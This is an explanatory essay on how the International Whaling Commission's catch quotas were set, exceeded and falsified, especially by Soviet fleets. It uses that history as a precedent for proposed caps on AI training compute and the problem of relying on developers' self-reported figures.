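# Whaling quotas as a model for limits on AI training compute

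## What do whaling quotas and compute caps limit?

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling. From its first meeting in 1949, it oversaw a catch limit on the total that the world's whaling fleets together could kill in one Antarctic season. The whaling countries later divided that total into national quotas. Since 1986 the Commission has set every commercial catch limit at zero. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the Commission now has 89 members and that a push to reopen commercial whaling failed at its latest meeting, which ended on 2 October 2026.

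A compute cap is a proposed ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Governments have so far used such thresholds less strictly, to decide which developers must report to them and test their models.

Both kinds of limit depend on a count. The IWC got its count from the whaling countries, and the Soviet Union, among others, sent in false figures for decades. Governments that regulate AI by computation get their numbers mostly from the AI developers, so they could face the same problem.

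### The convention of 1946

Whaling grew quickly in the Antarctic once companies had factory ships, which could process whales far from any station on land. A first treaty, in 1931, protected some kinds of whale and required licences, but it did not limit the total catch, which was rising, according to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment on Japan's later hunts. A second treaty followed in 1937. Its preamble, quoted in the judgment, stated the aim of securing "the prosperity of the whaling industry" and of maintaining the stock of whales for that purpose.

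Fifteen governments then signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington, and it came into force in November 1948. Its preamble sets out two aims, to safeguard whales for future generations and to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The drafters considered these aims compatible because, if hunters held back, whale stocks would grow and support larger catches. But the aims can conflict in any given year, and the convention leaves the Commission to weigh them. The Commission's rules must be based on scientific findings and also take into account the interests of the industry and of the people who buy whale products.

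Nearly all of the convention's rules about hunting are in an annex, the Schedule, which the members can amend without negotiating a new treaty. Each member government has one vote. Ordinary business needs a simple majority, while an amendment to the Schedule needs three-fourths of the votes cast. The Commission can use amendments to protect a species, open and close seasons or waters, and set minimum sizes and the maximum catch for a season. It passed the first *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Whaling Convention 1946* (1949) at its opening meeting in London. An amendment takes effect after about three months, except for a government that has formally objected in time.

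In 1950 the Commission added a Scientific Committee, made up mainly of scientists nominated by member governments. It now has about 200 members, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a page from the US agency NOAA Fisheries. The Committee advises the Commission but has no vote in its decisions.

The original Schedule set the Antarctic catch limit at 16,000 blue whale units, with one blue whale counting the same as two fin whales or six sei whales. Within two days of the end of each week, every government had to report the number of units its fleets had taken to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (BIWS) in Sandefjord, Norway. If, based on the running total, the fleets seemed likely to reach the limit before the season ended on 1 April, the Commission or a body it chose worked out when they would reach it and gave at least two weeks' notice. After that date, the factory-ship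 fleets could no longer lawfully kill baleen whales, the filter-feeding group that includes all the species in the unit.

Governments also had to give the Bureau a fuller record, listing the species, sex and length of each whale that a factory ship or land station processed, and the date and approximate position of the kill. The records were detailed on paper, and all the information in them came from the whaling side.

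### Who polices a whaling ship

A whaling fleet spent most of its season on the high seas, outside any country's territory. International law fills that gap through registration. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and on the high seas only that flag state has jurisdiction over it, apart from exceptions set by treaty. *UNCLOS*, the United Nations' 1982 law of the sea convention, states this rule, but the principle is older than the whaling convention. Under it, a British official had no right to board a Norwegian factory ship and count its whales unless Norway agreed. The legal textbook *Ship Registration* treats the flag state's responsibility as what states owe in return for the freedom of the seas, and adds that enforcing it "presents considerable difficulties".

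The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* is built on this principle. Under Article IX, each government punishes offences by its own people and vessels, then reports the offence and the penalty to the Commission. The Schedule required at least two inspectors on every factory ship, enough to keep watch around the clock. The government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them. The Commission had no inspectors of its own and could not impose fines.

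The drafters saw that crews had a motive to cheat. They barred bonuses to gunners and crews for whales that the convention forbade them to kill, and they wanted pay to depend on the whales' size and yield as well as their number. These rules gave gunners less reason to shoot undersized whales, but they could not stop a government that wanted its fleet to take more than it reported, because the same government employed the inspectors, compiled the weekly return and decided whether to prosecute.

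### Training compute

To train an AI model, a computer runs the model over a large body of data and adjusts its parameters, which are a very large set of numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations that a chip performs each second. FLOP/s describes the hardware, and FLOP describes the work done. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s for the kind of arithmetic that training uses. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one such chip running for a week performs

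312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time because they fall short of the rated speed.

Regulators adopted training compute as a measure largely because they had no better one that they could apply in time. They would rather regulate what a model can do, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn this only after the developer has trained the model, or even released it. A developer can easily estimate training compute before the run starts. Compute also costs money, so a rule that applies only to very large runs affects a few rich companies and no one else. Belfield expected frontier regulation to concern five to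 ten companies worldwide.

Training compute has also roughly tracked capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases. These relationships are known as scaling laws, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they note that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result.

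That erosion is now well along. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has become more important relative to the main training run. So has the computation that a finished model spends on each answer, which a user can increase to get better results.

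OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss instead. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Switching from compute to loss would probably make a limit more dependent on figures supplied by the companies themselves. Outsiders have some chance of noticing the chips, buildings and electricity that a large training run needs, but a company measures loss on its own model, and Kaplan remarks that companies rarely share it.

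### Thresholds and caps

A law can use an amount of compute as a threshold that triggers duties or as a cap that developers may not exceed. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still train it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, worked similarly, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look from regulators, but they advise against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks.

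A compute cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures, with prohibitions starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of those four also set a lower, regulated threshold.

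Developers would presumably be much more tempted to understate their compute under a cap than under a threshold. Staying below a threshold this way saves a developer some paperwork and testing, whereas evading a cap lets it build a model that the rules forbid, perhaps one that no law-abiding competitor has. A good record of honest declarations under today's thresholds would therefore be only weak evidence about how developers would behave under a cap.

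The IWC's catch limit was a cap in this sense. Once the fleets had reached it, hunting had to stop.

### A season's total and a single run

The catch limit and the usual compute cap nevertheless apply to different things. The 16,000 units were a season's total, shared by all fleets. The convention barred the Commission from setting quotas for individual factory ships or groups of them, and from restricting how many factory ships took part. To comply with the catch limit, a captain only had to stop when the season closed.

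Most compute proposals limit individual training runs. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a cap on the compute used to train one AI as the standard case. Under such a cap, one run does not reduce the compute allowed for any other. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, a developer could train ten models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, without breaking the rule. Finke accepts that such a cap would not stop progress even if it were set below current levels, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

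A few of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also restrict FLOP/s, and therefore the size of a computing facility, and two include caps on chip production. A production cap is the closest equivalent in this literature to the total quota for a whaling season, because it limits how many chips everyone can have in total.

False figures cause different harm in the two designs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Antarctic fleets take 2,000 units a week, and that one fleet takes 400 of these but reports 200. The Bureau then counts only 1,800 a week, so its running total reaches the limit of 16,000 after almost nine weeks instead of eight. By then the fleets have killed nearly 17,800 units. The false report delays the closing date for every fleet, so the honest fleets unknowingly help to exceed the limit. The error also enters the catch record that scientists use to assess the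 stocks.

A per-run cap has no shared total for false reports to distort, so a false declaration conceals one model without changing anyone else's limit. But that one model could be exactly the system the cap was meant to prevent, whereas a few hundred unreported whales made a bad season only slightly worse. A per-run cap also requires someone to decide where one training run ends and the next begins, a problem whaling quotas never had because a dead whale is plainly one whale.

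### Where the figures come from

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined compute rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all of them relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking that a figure was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed all of its training runs.

An international cap could be stricter, and most of the designs that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include on-site inspectors. It would still start with declarations, because most existing chips would come under control when the parties declared them on joining. Facilities that a party left out would have to be found by other means, which is harder for smaller facilities. If the search fails, the agreement covers "only the compute that actors choose to show".

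Writers on AI agreements have looked for precedents mostly in arms control. The July 2026 survey in Finke covers nuclear, naval, missile and biological weapons treaties, along with the Paris Agreement on climate and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, but it leaves out whaling. The omission is understandable, since Finke's subject is how such agreements end and the survey keeps to other large-scale risks. But Finke also assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is the damage to a country's reputation if it breaks the agreement. IWC members were in much the same position for decades, and a violation damages a country's reputation only if someone discovers it.

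## How were whaling quotas set, and why were they too high?

In 1932, whaling companies invented a unit for catch limits to keep up the price of whale oil. Governments adopted the unit in 1944, along with a total limit that nobody could justify from what was known about the whale stocks. For most of the next twenty years, the limit stayed close to what the fleets could catch, while scientists' estimates of what the stocks could sustain fell further and further below it.

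### A unit for the oil market

In the 1930–31 season, 41 factory ships and 200 catchers (the fast boats that chase and harpoon the whales) produced 3.6 million barrels of oil in the Antarctic, according to the fisheries scientist Sidney Holt in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. Soap and margarine makers could not use that much. The price fell from £25 to £10 a ton within a few months, according to the review *Le Nord* (1938), and the Norwegian fleet stayed at home the next season.

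In June 1932 most of the companies signed an agreement to hold production down. A Falkland Islands government file, *Restriction of whaling operations in the Antarctic during the season 1932-33* (1932), contains the text. The companies took the mean of their 1930–31 output and the capacity of their ships, which came to 3,115,700 barrels, and cut it by 38 percent:

3,115,700 × 0.62 = 1,931,734 barrels.

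The barrel limit was equivalent to about 17,560 "computed blue whales", at an estimated 110 barrels each. Each company received one quota in barrels and another in whales. The whale quota was meant to discourage waste, because a company that got more oil out of each carcass could exceed its barrel quota by up to 10 percent but could not kill more whales. One computed blue whale equalled two fin whales, three humpbacks or five sei whales. The humpback and sei figures later settled at 2.5 and 6, giving the Blue Whale Unit (BWU) that the IWC inherited.

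These ratios compare how much oil the animals yield, and don't account for how many whales of each species are left or how fast they breed. Between 1932–33 and 1935–36, oil output stayed at about 2.4 million barrels a season, but the number of whales killed rose from 24,327 to 30,991. *Le Nord* attributed the rise to a sharp fall in the catch of blue whales, which the hunters had replaced with smaller species.

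### The choice of 16,000

Seven governments agreed on the figure of 16,000 BWU at a conference in 1944, before the IWC existed. Norway proposed it, while the United States wanted 15,000 and Britain 20,000. Holt reports that they all thought establishing the principle of a total limit was more important than finding the right number. The figure came from three senior scientists, one from each of those countries, who pointed out that it would limit catches to half the 1937–38 level. They did not know how large the stocks were, but assumed they had grown during the war, which later research failed to confirm. The Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past".

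They expected the Commission to correct the number later, but a correction needed three-fourths of the votes. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, observed that each cut came only after the fleets had been unable to fill the existing limit. The record mostly fits their observation. The Commission made its first cut, to 15,500 units, in 1953, just after a season in which the fleets had taken only 14,867.

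### One limit for four species

A limit of 15,000 blue whale units (BWU) allowed the fleets to kill 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales, 37,500 humpbacks, 90,000 sei whales, or any equivalent mixture. The limit therefore protected no single species. If blue whales became scarce, the fleets could catch fin whales instead, and later sei whales, without exceeding the limit.

The official catch figures in the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965) show this substitution. They cover the factory-ship fleets in the Antarctic:

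| Season | Blue | Fin | Humpback | Sei | Total in BWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–50 | 6,168 | 18,061 | 2,117 | 101 | 16,062 |
| 1955–56 | 1,611 | 25,289 | 1,432 | 276 | 14,874 |
| 1961–62 | 1,118 | 26,438 | 309 | 4,749 | 15,253 |
| 1963–64 | 112 | 13,870 | 2 | 8,286 | 8,429 |

The catch in 1961–62 was 1,118 + 26,438/2 + 309/2.5 + 4,749/6, or about 15,250 units. That was only 5 percent less than in 1949–50, but whalers caught 82 percent fewer blue whales and killed about 6,000 more animals in total.

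The blue whale catch fell from 8,865 in 1946–47 to 3,866 in 1952–53, when blue and fin whales still had the same season. Part of the later fall came from regulation, since from 1953–54 the Commission opened the blue whale season later than the fin whale season. If the fleets had hunted only blue whales, the hunt would eventually have become unprofitable, giving the survivors some relief. But fin whales kept the fleets in business, and the gunners went on shooting the blue whales they met. The fleets turned to sei whales last. Best, in *The SOWER programme in the Antarctic*, reports that the sei whale catch reached almost 20,000 in 1964–65 and cites the rise as a demonstration that the blue whale unit (BWU) could not prevent overexploitation.

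Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. In 1954, two of the three Norwegians on the Commission's scientific sub-committee called this unworkable, and the sub-committee made no recommendation. In 1963, the Commission was still defending the blue whale unit (BWU) as the only method it could administer.

The total also covered only factory ships, not land stations such as those on South Georgia, which took about 2,700 fin whales in 1954–55 in addition to the fleets' catch. In 1966, scientists found that land stations across the southern hemisphere were taking about 30 percent of what the blue, fin and sei stocks together could replace.

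### The race for the catch

All the fleets shared one total quota, so rivals could catch any whale that a fleet left alone. British and Norwegian delegates had foreseen this problem in 1946 and wanted the convention to allow national shares. The American delegation opposed national shares on principle, and at its insistence the convention forbade the Commission to set them. Holt blames this ban for what people came to call the "whaling Olympics".

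The companies competed by sending more and faster boats. Between 1946–47 and 1951–52, the number of catchers rose from 129 to 263, and their average engine power rose by more than 40 percent. The season shrank from 121 days to 64. Total oil production rose by only 19 percent, so the average catcher's production fell from 13,398 barrels to 7,813. By 1955–56, the season lasted only 58 days.

The race between fleets did harm by making a lower limit unaffordable, because owners had paid for large ships and boats that hunted for a few weeks each year. The race did not in itself kill more whales, since the limit was 16,000 units whether the fleets took them in two months or four. All the companies except the Soviet one agreed to restrict the number of catcher boats per factory ship, and in 1956–57 the fleets sent 32 fewer boats and the season lengthened to 69 days. The one Soviet fleet had about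 twice as many catchers as the others allowed themselves.

A shared ceiling on chip production might start a race like this, unless governments divided it up before chipmakers began competing for it. A cap on the compute used in any single training run would not, because it isn't a shared total.

### Uncertainty and the Dutch fleet

By 1954 the scientific sub-committee thought that the stocks might sustain a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 BWU. Its members expected the Commission to refuse a cut that large, so they recommended 14,500 for 1955–56 as a first step. The Commission chose 15,000 for that season and 14,500 for the next. Holt accuses the scientists of playing politics. Their caution did do harm, because the Commission bargained upwards from a figure that was already a compromise.

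The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper would not endorse even a quota of 14,500 without more time to study the question. In 1956 he dissented when the other members agreed that the fin whale catch needed to be cut urgently and substantially. A year later scientists from France, Japan, Norway and Britain warned that the kill was "dangerously high", but conceded they had no conclusive proof of a heavy decline. Slijper replied that the evidence was too weak for any recommendation, and asked for experiments in which young whales would be marked so that scientists could test their methods of estimating age.

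This was a respectable scientific request. It also suited the Netherlands, which had a single factory ship. If the limit fell, Norway could leave one of its several fleets at home, but the Dutch company had to run its one ship at a profit or close down. In 1958 the Dutch delegation went further, proposing to raise the limit to 16,000 and exclude humpbacks from the count. Some critics later accused Slijper of dishonesty. Holt, who opposed him at the time, finds only slight circumstantial evidence for this and notes that Slijper had supplied more scientific material than anyone else in 1954.

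Slijper was right that the methods were poor. Scientists later gave up two of the three ways of estimating age and found that the third, counting layers in the whale's ear plug, made fin whales seem half as old as they were. But the correct ages would have strengthened the case that the fin whale was declining rapidly. Uncertainty about the stocks meant that they could be in worse condition than estimated, as well as better. Under the Commission's procedure, however, uncertainty led only to delay, because the old quota stayed in force without agreement on a new one. In both 1957 and 1958, the majority did not propose a number. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics also had the catches of each factory ship, but the scientists could not see the figures because they were commercially sensitive.

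### Shares, and a market in ships

At the Commission's 1958 meeting, the British delegate suggested that the five countries with Antarctic fleets divide the catch among themselves. The convention barred the Commission from dividing it, so the countries had to negotiate outside the Commission. They soon agreed on 20 percent for the Soviet Union, which was building new factory ships, but not on how to split the rest. Norway, the Netherlands and Japan gave notice that they would leave the convention unless the talks succeeded. Norway and the Netherlands left in the middle of 1959, but Japan stayed.

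The Commission suspended the catch limit for 1960–61 and 1961–62 to make it easier for the countries that had left to come back, and each country set its own limit. In 1961–62 Japan allowed itself 6,680 units, Norway 5,100, the Soviet Union 3,000, Britain 1,800 and the Netherlands 1,200. The total, 17,780, was more than the Commission had ever permitted and about 2,500 more than the fleets managed to catch.

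The negotiators had by then come close to a division: 33 percent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for Britain and 6 for the Netherlands. Norway had returned to the convention, the Netherlands rejoined in May 1962, and the five governments signed the agreement in June. A country that sold a factory ship could transfer part of its national quota with it, and Japan was already buying. The shares moved as follows, in percent:

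| Country | Original division | June 1962 | 1963–64 | After October 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 33 | 41 | 46 | 52 |
| Norway | 32 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Soviet Union | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Britain | 9 | 5 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |

The original division and the last column come from Holt. The Committee for Whaling Statistics confirms the shares for 1963–64 and attributes Japan's gain to its purchase of one Norwegian and two British factory ships. Japan wanted the national quotas more than the ships. It sent seven factory ships to the Antarctic in 1963–64, the same number as the season before, and did not use the last ship it bought from Britain there. Holt writes that buyers commonly scrapped such ships or put them to other uses, so the price of a fleet was in effect the price of its quota share.

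National quotas ended the race. Countries with a guaranteed share had less reason to hurry, and surplus ships left the industry. But the quotas did little to protect the whales, because the total was now higher than the fleets could fill. In 1963–64, Japan and the Soviet Union reported catches almost exactly equal to their quotas, while Norway took 1,485 of its 2,800 units and the Netherlands 343 of its 600.

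In the 1970s the mathematician Colin Clark showed why a whaling company would not spare slow-breeding animals even if it knew that no rival could take them. Many people at the time expected more from fixed shares because they assumed that it would. In a made-up example, a stock of whales is worth £100 million as oil and meat and grows by 4 percent a year. A company that kills only the growth earns £4 million a year forever. A company that kills the whole stock and invests the money at 8 percent earns £8 million a year. The example leaves out the cost of hunting, which rises as whales get scarce, but the argument rests mainly on comparing the growth rate with the interest rate. Salvesen, the biggest British whaling company, wound down its Antarctic business over about seven years and put the profits into road haulage.

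### The Committee of Three

The departures of 1959 had brought the Commission close to collapse. In 1960, again on a British suggestion, it decided to appoint three specialists in population dynamics (the mathematics of how animal numbers change) from countries with no Antarctic fleet. The three were Chapman from the United States, Allen from New Zealand and Holt from Britain. Britain still had a fleet, but the members accepted Holt because he worked for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The Commission declared that it would match the catch limit to their findings by 31 July 1964. Japan's delegation supported the plan only in principle and later refused to commit itself to the specialists' advice before it was written.

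The committee put more than a million items of data on punch cards. It reported in 1963, after losing about a year because the whaling countries did not release an £8,000 budget in time. It found that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. The fin whale stock could replace about 5,000 animals a year, equal to 2,500 BWU, but the fleets had just taken 18,668. If they went on taking more than 5,000, the committee expected the stock to come near extinction within 10 to 20 years. If they stopped after one more season, the stock could recover in about 11 years to a level that would support an annual catch of 20,000.

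In the 1950s, the majority had said that the catch was too high without saying by how much, and one dissenter could delay action. Now the Commission had an estimate of the yield and a forecast for each course of action. Japanese scientists disputed the estimate and offered higher ones, but even those were below the limit in force. The committee could therefore answer that the disagreement didn't affect the decision, because either estimate meant cutting the limit.

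The Commission cut the limit from 15,000 blue whale units to 10,000, though the lowest proposal was 4,000. Holt says that many delegates who favoured 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected the whaling countries to reject anything lower, which would bring back the old limit. The fleets then caught 8,429 units. At the next meeting, in June 1964, the United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units, falling to 2,000 over three seasons. The four countries that still had fleets blocked this, and the others would not vote for a limit far above the scientific advice. The Commission therefore missed its deadline for following that advice and set no limit for 1964–65, leaving only a voluntary limit of 8,000 units.

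A special meeting in May 1965 ended the deadlock with a unanimous vote for 4,500 units, and at the regular meeting that summer the members also promised to reduce catches below the estimated yield of fin and sei whales by 1967–68. The Food and Agriculture Organization, which had been helping with the assessments, had warned that it would not work with the Commission if its results merely served "the more efficient destruction of the resource". Johan Ruud, the Norwegian chairman of the Scientific Committee, had resigned because the Commission kept ignoring the committee's advice. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered compared with the growing shortage of whales. By Holt's figures, Norway had taken only 57 percent of its share of the voluntary limit.

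### Limits against advice

The next table compares the limits with the advice, in BWU. The figures for limits and catches up to 1963–64 come from the official statistics, and nearly all of them match Holt's account. The later figures and the advice come from Holt's account. Where he gives separate yields for fin and sei whales, the table adds them together.

| Season | Catch limit | Reported catch | Scientific advice |
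|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–50 to 1951–52 | 16,000 | 16,008 to 16,416 | No figure |
| 1952–53 | 16,000 | 14,867 | No figure |
| 1953–54 | 15,500 | 15,456 | No figure |
| 1954–55 | 15,500 | 15,324 | No figure |
| 1955–56 | 15,000 | 14,874 | 14,500, as a step towards 11,000–12,000 |
| 1956–57 | 14,500 | 14,745 | Substantial cut in fin whales |
| 1957–58 | 14,500 | 14,851 | Further reduction, no figure |
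| 1958–59 | 15,000 | 15,301 | Catch too high, no figure |
| 1959–60 | 15,000 | 15,512 | Catch too high, no figure |
| 1960–61 | None | 16,434 | Protect blue whales |
| 1961–62 | None | 15,253 | Committee of Three at work |
| 1962–63 | 15,000 | 11,306 | Committee of Three at work |
| 1963–64 | 10,000 | 8,429 | Fin whales below 2,500, no blue or humpback |
| 1964–65 | None (8,000 voluntary) | About 7,000 | As before |
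| 1965–66 | 4,500 | 4,089 | About 2,500 |
| 1966–67 | 3,500 | 3,511 | Below 3,000 |
| 1967–68 | 3,200 | 2,804 | Yield of 3,100–3,600 |
| 1968–69 | 3,200 | 2,469 | Yield of about 3,200–3,400 |
| 1969–70 | 2,700 | 2,477 | Yield of 2,480 or less (majority) |
| 1970–71 | 2,700 | 2,470 | Yield of 2,180 (majority) |
| 1971–72 | 2,300 | Below the limit | Yield of 1,930 (majority) |

For 1964–65, Holt repeats the previous season's catch, evidently by mistake. The percentages he gives for each country imply a total catch of about 7,000. The limit rose in 1958–59 because all five whaling countries had objected to a limit of 14,500.

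The gap between the catch limit and the scientific advice was widest in the early 1960s and had nearly closed by 1967–68. Even then, the badly depleted stocks had little chance to recover, because a catch equal to the sustainable yield keeps a stock at its current size. Later work also showed that the estimates, including those of Holt's own committee, had been far too optimistic. In most of the last seasons, the fleets could not find enough whales to reach the limit. The Commission dropped the BWU in 1972 and set separate limits for each species from the 1972–73 season.

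### Depletion within the rules

The collapse began too early to blame on Soviet fleets, although they were killing many more whales than they reported. Until 1959 the Soviet Union had one of about twenty Antarctic factory ships. By then the yearly catch of blue whales had fallen from 8,865 to 1,191, and most of the Commission's scientists had concluded that the fin whale was declining as well.

The figures for 1963–64 allow a rough test of the quotas, leaving out the Soviet catch. Japan, Norway and the Netherlands reported 6,428 units between them. Even if they had killed every blue, humpback and sei whale taken that season, those species would account for only about 1,490 units. The other 4,930 or so units must have been fin whales. That is nearly 9,900 animals, about twice what the Committee of Three thought the stock could replace. All three countries were within their national quotas,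 and the fleets as a whole were within the catch limit.

*Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) likewise attributes the depletion to both the illegal Soviet catch and the poorly managed legal whaling of other nations. Honest catch reports would have given the scientists better data and might have let them warn the Commission earlier and more firmly. But they would not have saved the quota system, because in 1963 the Commission had a clear warning from the figures it had and still allowed a catch of 10,000 units.

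## How did whaling fleets hide their catches, and why did no one act?

From 1948 until the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed about three whales for every two that the Soviet Union reported. Their crews kept accurate but secret catch records, and officials then edited the figures for the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (BIWS). Rival whalers and scientists suspected cheating from the early 1950s, yet no member of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) ever formally accused the Soviet Union.

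In November 1993, Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, revealed the illegal hunt to about 1,500 marine mammal scientists at a conference in Galveston, Texas. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), a memoir by Berzin, a biologist who had sailed with the fleets, the editors compare the speech to a national confession. Several former Soviet biologists then helped Western scientists correct the record. Some had kept the real data at considerable personal risk, while people who had promoted the illegal hunt destroyed much of the rest.

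### Targets and bonuses

The Soviet state owned the whaling industry, and its planning committee set production targets for every fleet. Ivashchenko and colleagues interviewed former whalers and biologists and read the fleets' secret reports. They found that crews earned a bonus of 25 percent of their salary for meeting the target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. Planners often raised the target after a fleet met it. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, one of the two largest factory ships ever built, had a target of 128,500 tons and produced 141,939. Its target rose to 138,150 tons the next season, and it beat that too. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and workers with poor ratings lost their places for the following season.

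These tons were the estimated weight of whole whales, not of the oil and meat they yielded. The same ministry ran both whaling and fishing and used one measure for both industries. This made little difference for fish, because most of a fish ends up as product. But a whaling crew could measure a rotten carcass, add its weight to the total and throw it overboard.

The targets took no account of the IWC's limits, and eventually there were too few whales that could be legally caught to meet them. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) quotes the inspectors who sailed with the *Dalniy Vostok* in the North Pacific in 1966. Its fleet killed 6,006 whales that year, 4,391 of them in violation of the rules, and still missed its target.

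When a whaler or scientist asked about the illegal catches, Soviet officials usually gave two answers. The first was that other countries had already killed so many whales that the Soviet catch could hardly matter. The second was that those countries were cheating too, so any whale a Soviet crew spared would only make money for a capitalist. The second answer was partly true, because Japanese whalers were also falsifying their figures.

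### Inspectors on the same bonus

The ministry that ran the Soviet fleets also appointed and paid their inspectors, who received production bonuses just as the whalers did. In 1967, the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* described their main task as helping the fleet fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations.

These two goals conflicted that September. The fleet had missed its August target, and Moscow wanted more baleen whales to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. Off Sakhalin Island, the whalers found a group of right whales, which the convention fully protected, and killed 126 of them. The fleet beat its monthly tonnage target by 69 percent. The inspectors issued a penalty for only one of the 132 right whales the fleet killed that year. They wrote that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the rules.

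Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. In 1968, those on the *Dalniy Vostok* at first forbade the hunting of undersized whales. Officials in Moscow then telegraphed them to work with the fleet's managers to make sure it met its target, and in late May the fleet began killing undersized whales on a large scale. Later, two more telegrams arrived together. In one, a deputy minister condemned the illegal catches, and in the other, officials raised the target by 12,000 tons. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and at one point the fleet caught nothing for three days. By autumn, however, the inspectors wrote that no warning or fine could slow the killing, because the fleet would otherwise miss its target. That year, the inspector with another fleet cabled Moscow that the captain was hunting bowhead whales, a protected species. The captain continued for two weeks before the ministry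 told him to stop.

The fines were too small to deter anyone. One inspector's report from 1968 lists 869 illegal whales and fines totalling 1,540 roubles for 21 people, or about 73 roubles each. Average basic pay in one fleet was 3,600 roubles a year in 1964, so a 25 percent bonus over a full year would have been 900 roubles. The captains and harpooners who paid the fines earned considerably more than the average.

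The presence of outsiders may have deterred illegal catches. Norwegians sailed on the *Slava*, the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, during its first two seasons, and the illegal catches began in the third.

### Two sets of records

For every whale, the catcher's crew filled in the front of a form called a whale passport, giving the species and the time and position of the kill. When the whale reached the factory ship, scientists filled in the back with its sex, length and other biological details. Because the forms were secret, nobody had much reason to falsify them. The forms went to research institutes at the end of the season, and the rules required the institutes to destroy them within months. The biologist Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 passports, which cover fifteen years of hunting by one Antarctic fleet.

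Every day or every week during the season, a whaling inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling removed illegal whales from the catch figures. At the end of the season they edited all the data in the same way, leaving in a few infractions to make the figures more believable. The Ministry of Fisheries probably then adjusted the fleets' figures so that their total stayed within the Soviet quota, although one former inspector recalls that fleets sometimes sent false data straight to the Bureau.

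The editors left out protected whales, calves, nursing mothers and whales killed in closed waters or seasons. They also changed the recorded lengths and sexes of whales. They might add half a metre or a metre to a whale slightly below the legal minimum, or combine two or three small whales into one large one. These changes could distort the tonnage, which the ministry calculated from length, so the editors sometimes reduced the lengths of large whales to compensate.

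The Soviet fleets also reported false catches of legal species to account for the oil and meat from protected whales. A blue whale might be recorded as a fin whale, so the Soviet Union reported more fin whales than its fleets had killed. The historian Kurk Dorsey has suggested another motive. By exaggerating their catch during the season, the Soviet fleets could have made the Bureau's running total reach the limit early, sending their rivals home and leaving them to hunt alone. Ivashchenko and Clapham briefly checked the catch data and did not find enough over-reporting for this to have worked.

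The next table uses figures from Ivashchenko and Clapham to compare the catches the Soviet Union reported with the number of whales its fleets killed. The Antarctic figures cover 1946 to 1986, and the North Pacific figures cover 1948 to 1979.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
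| Sei, Antarctic | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Bryde's, Antarctic | 19 | 1,468 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Other, Antarctic | 1,539 | 1,405 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
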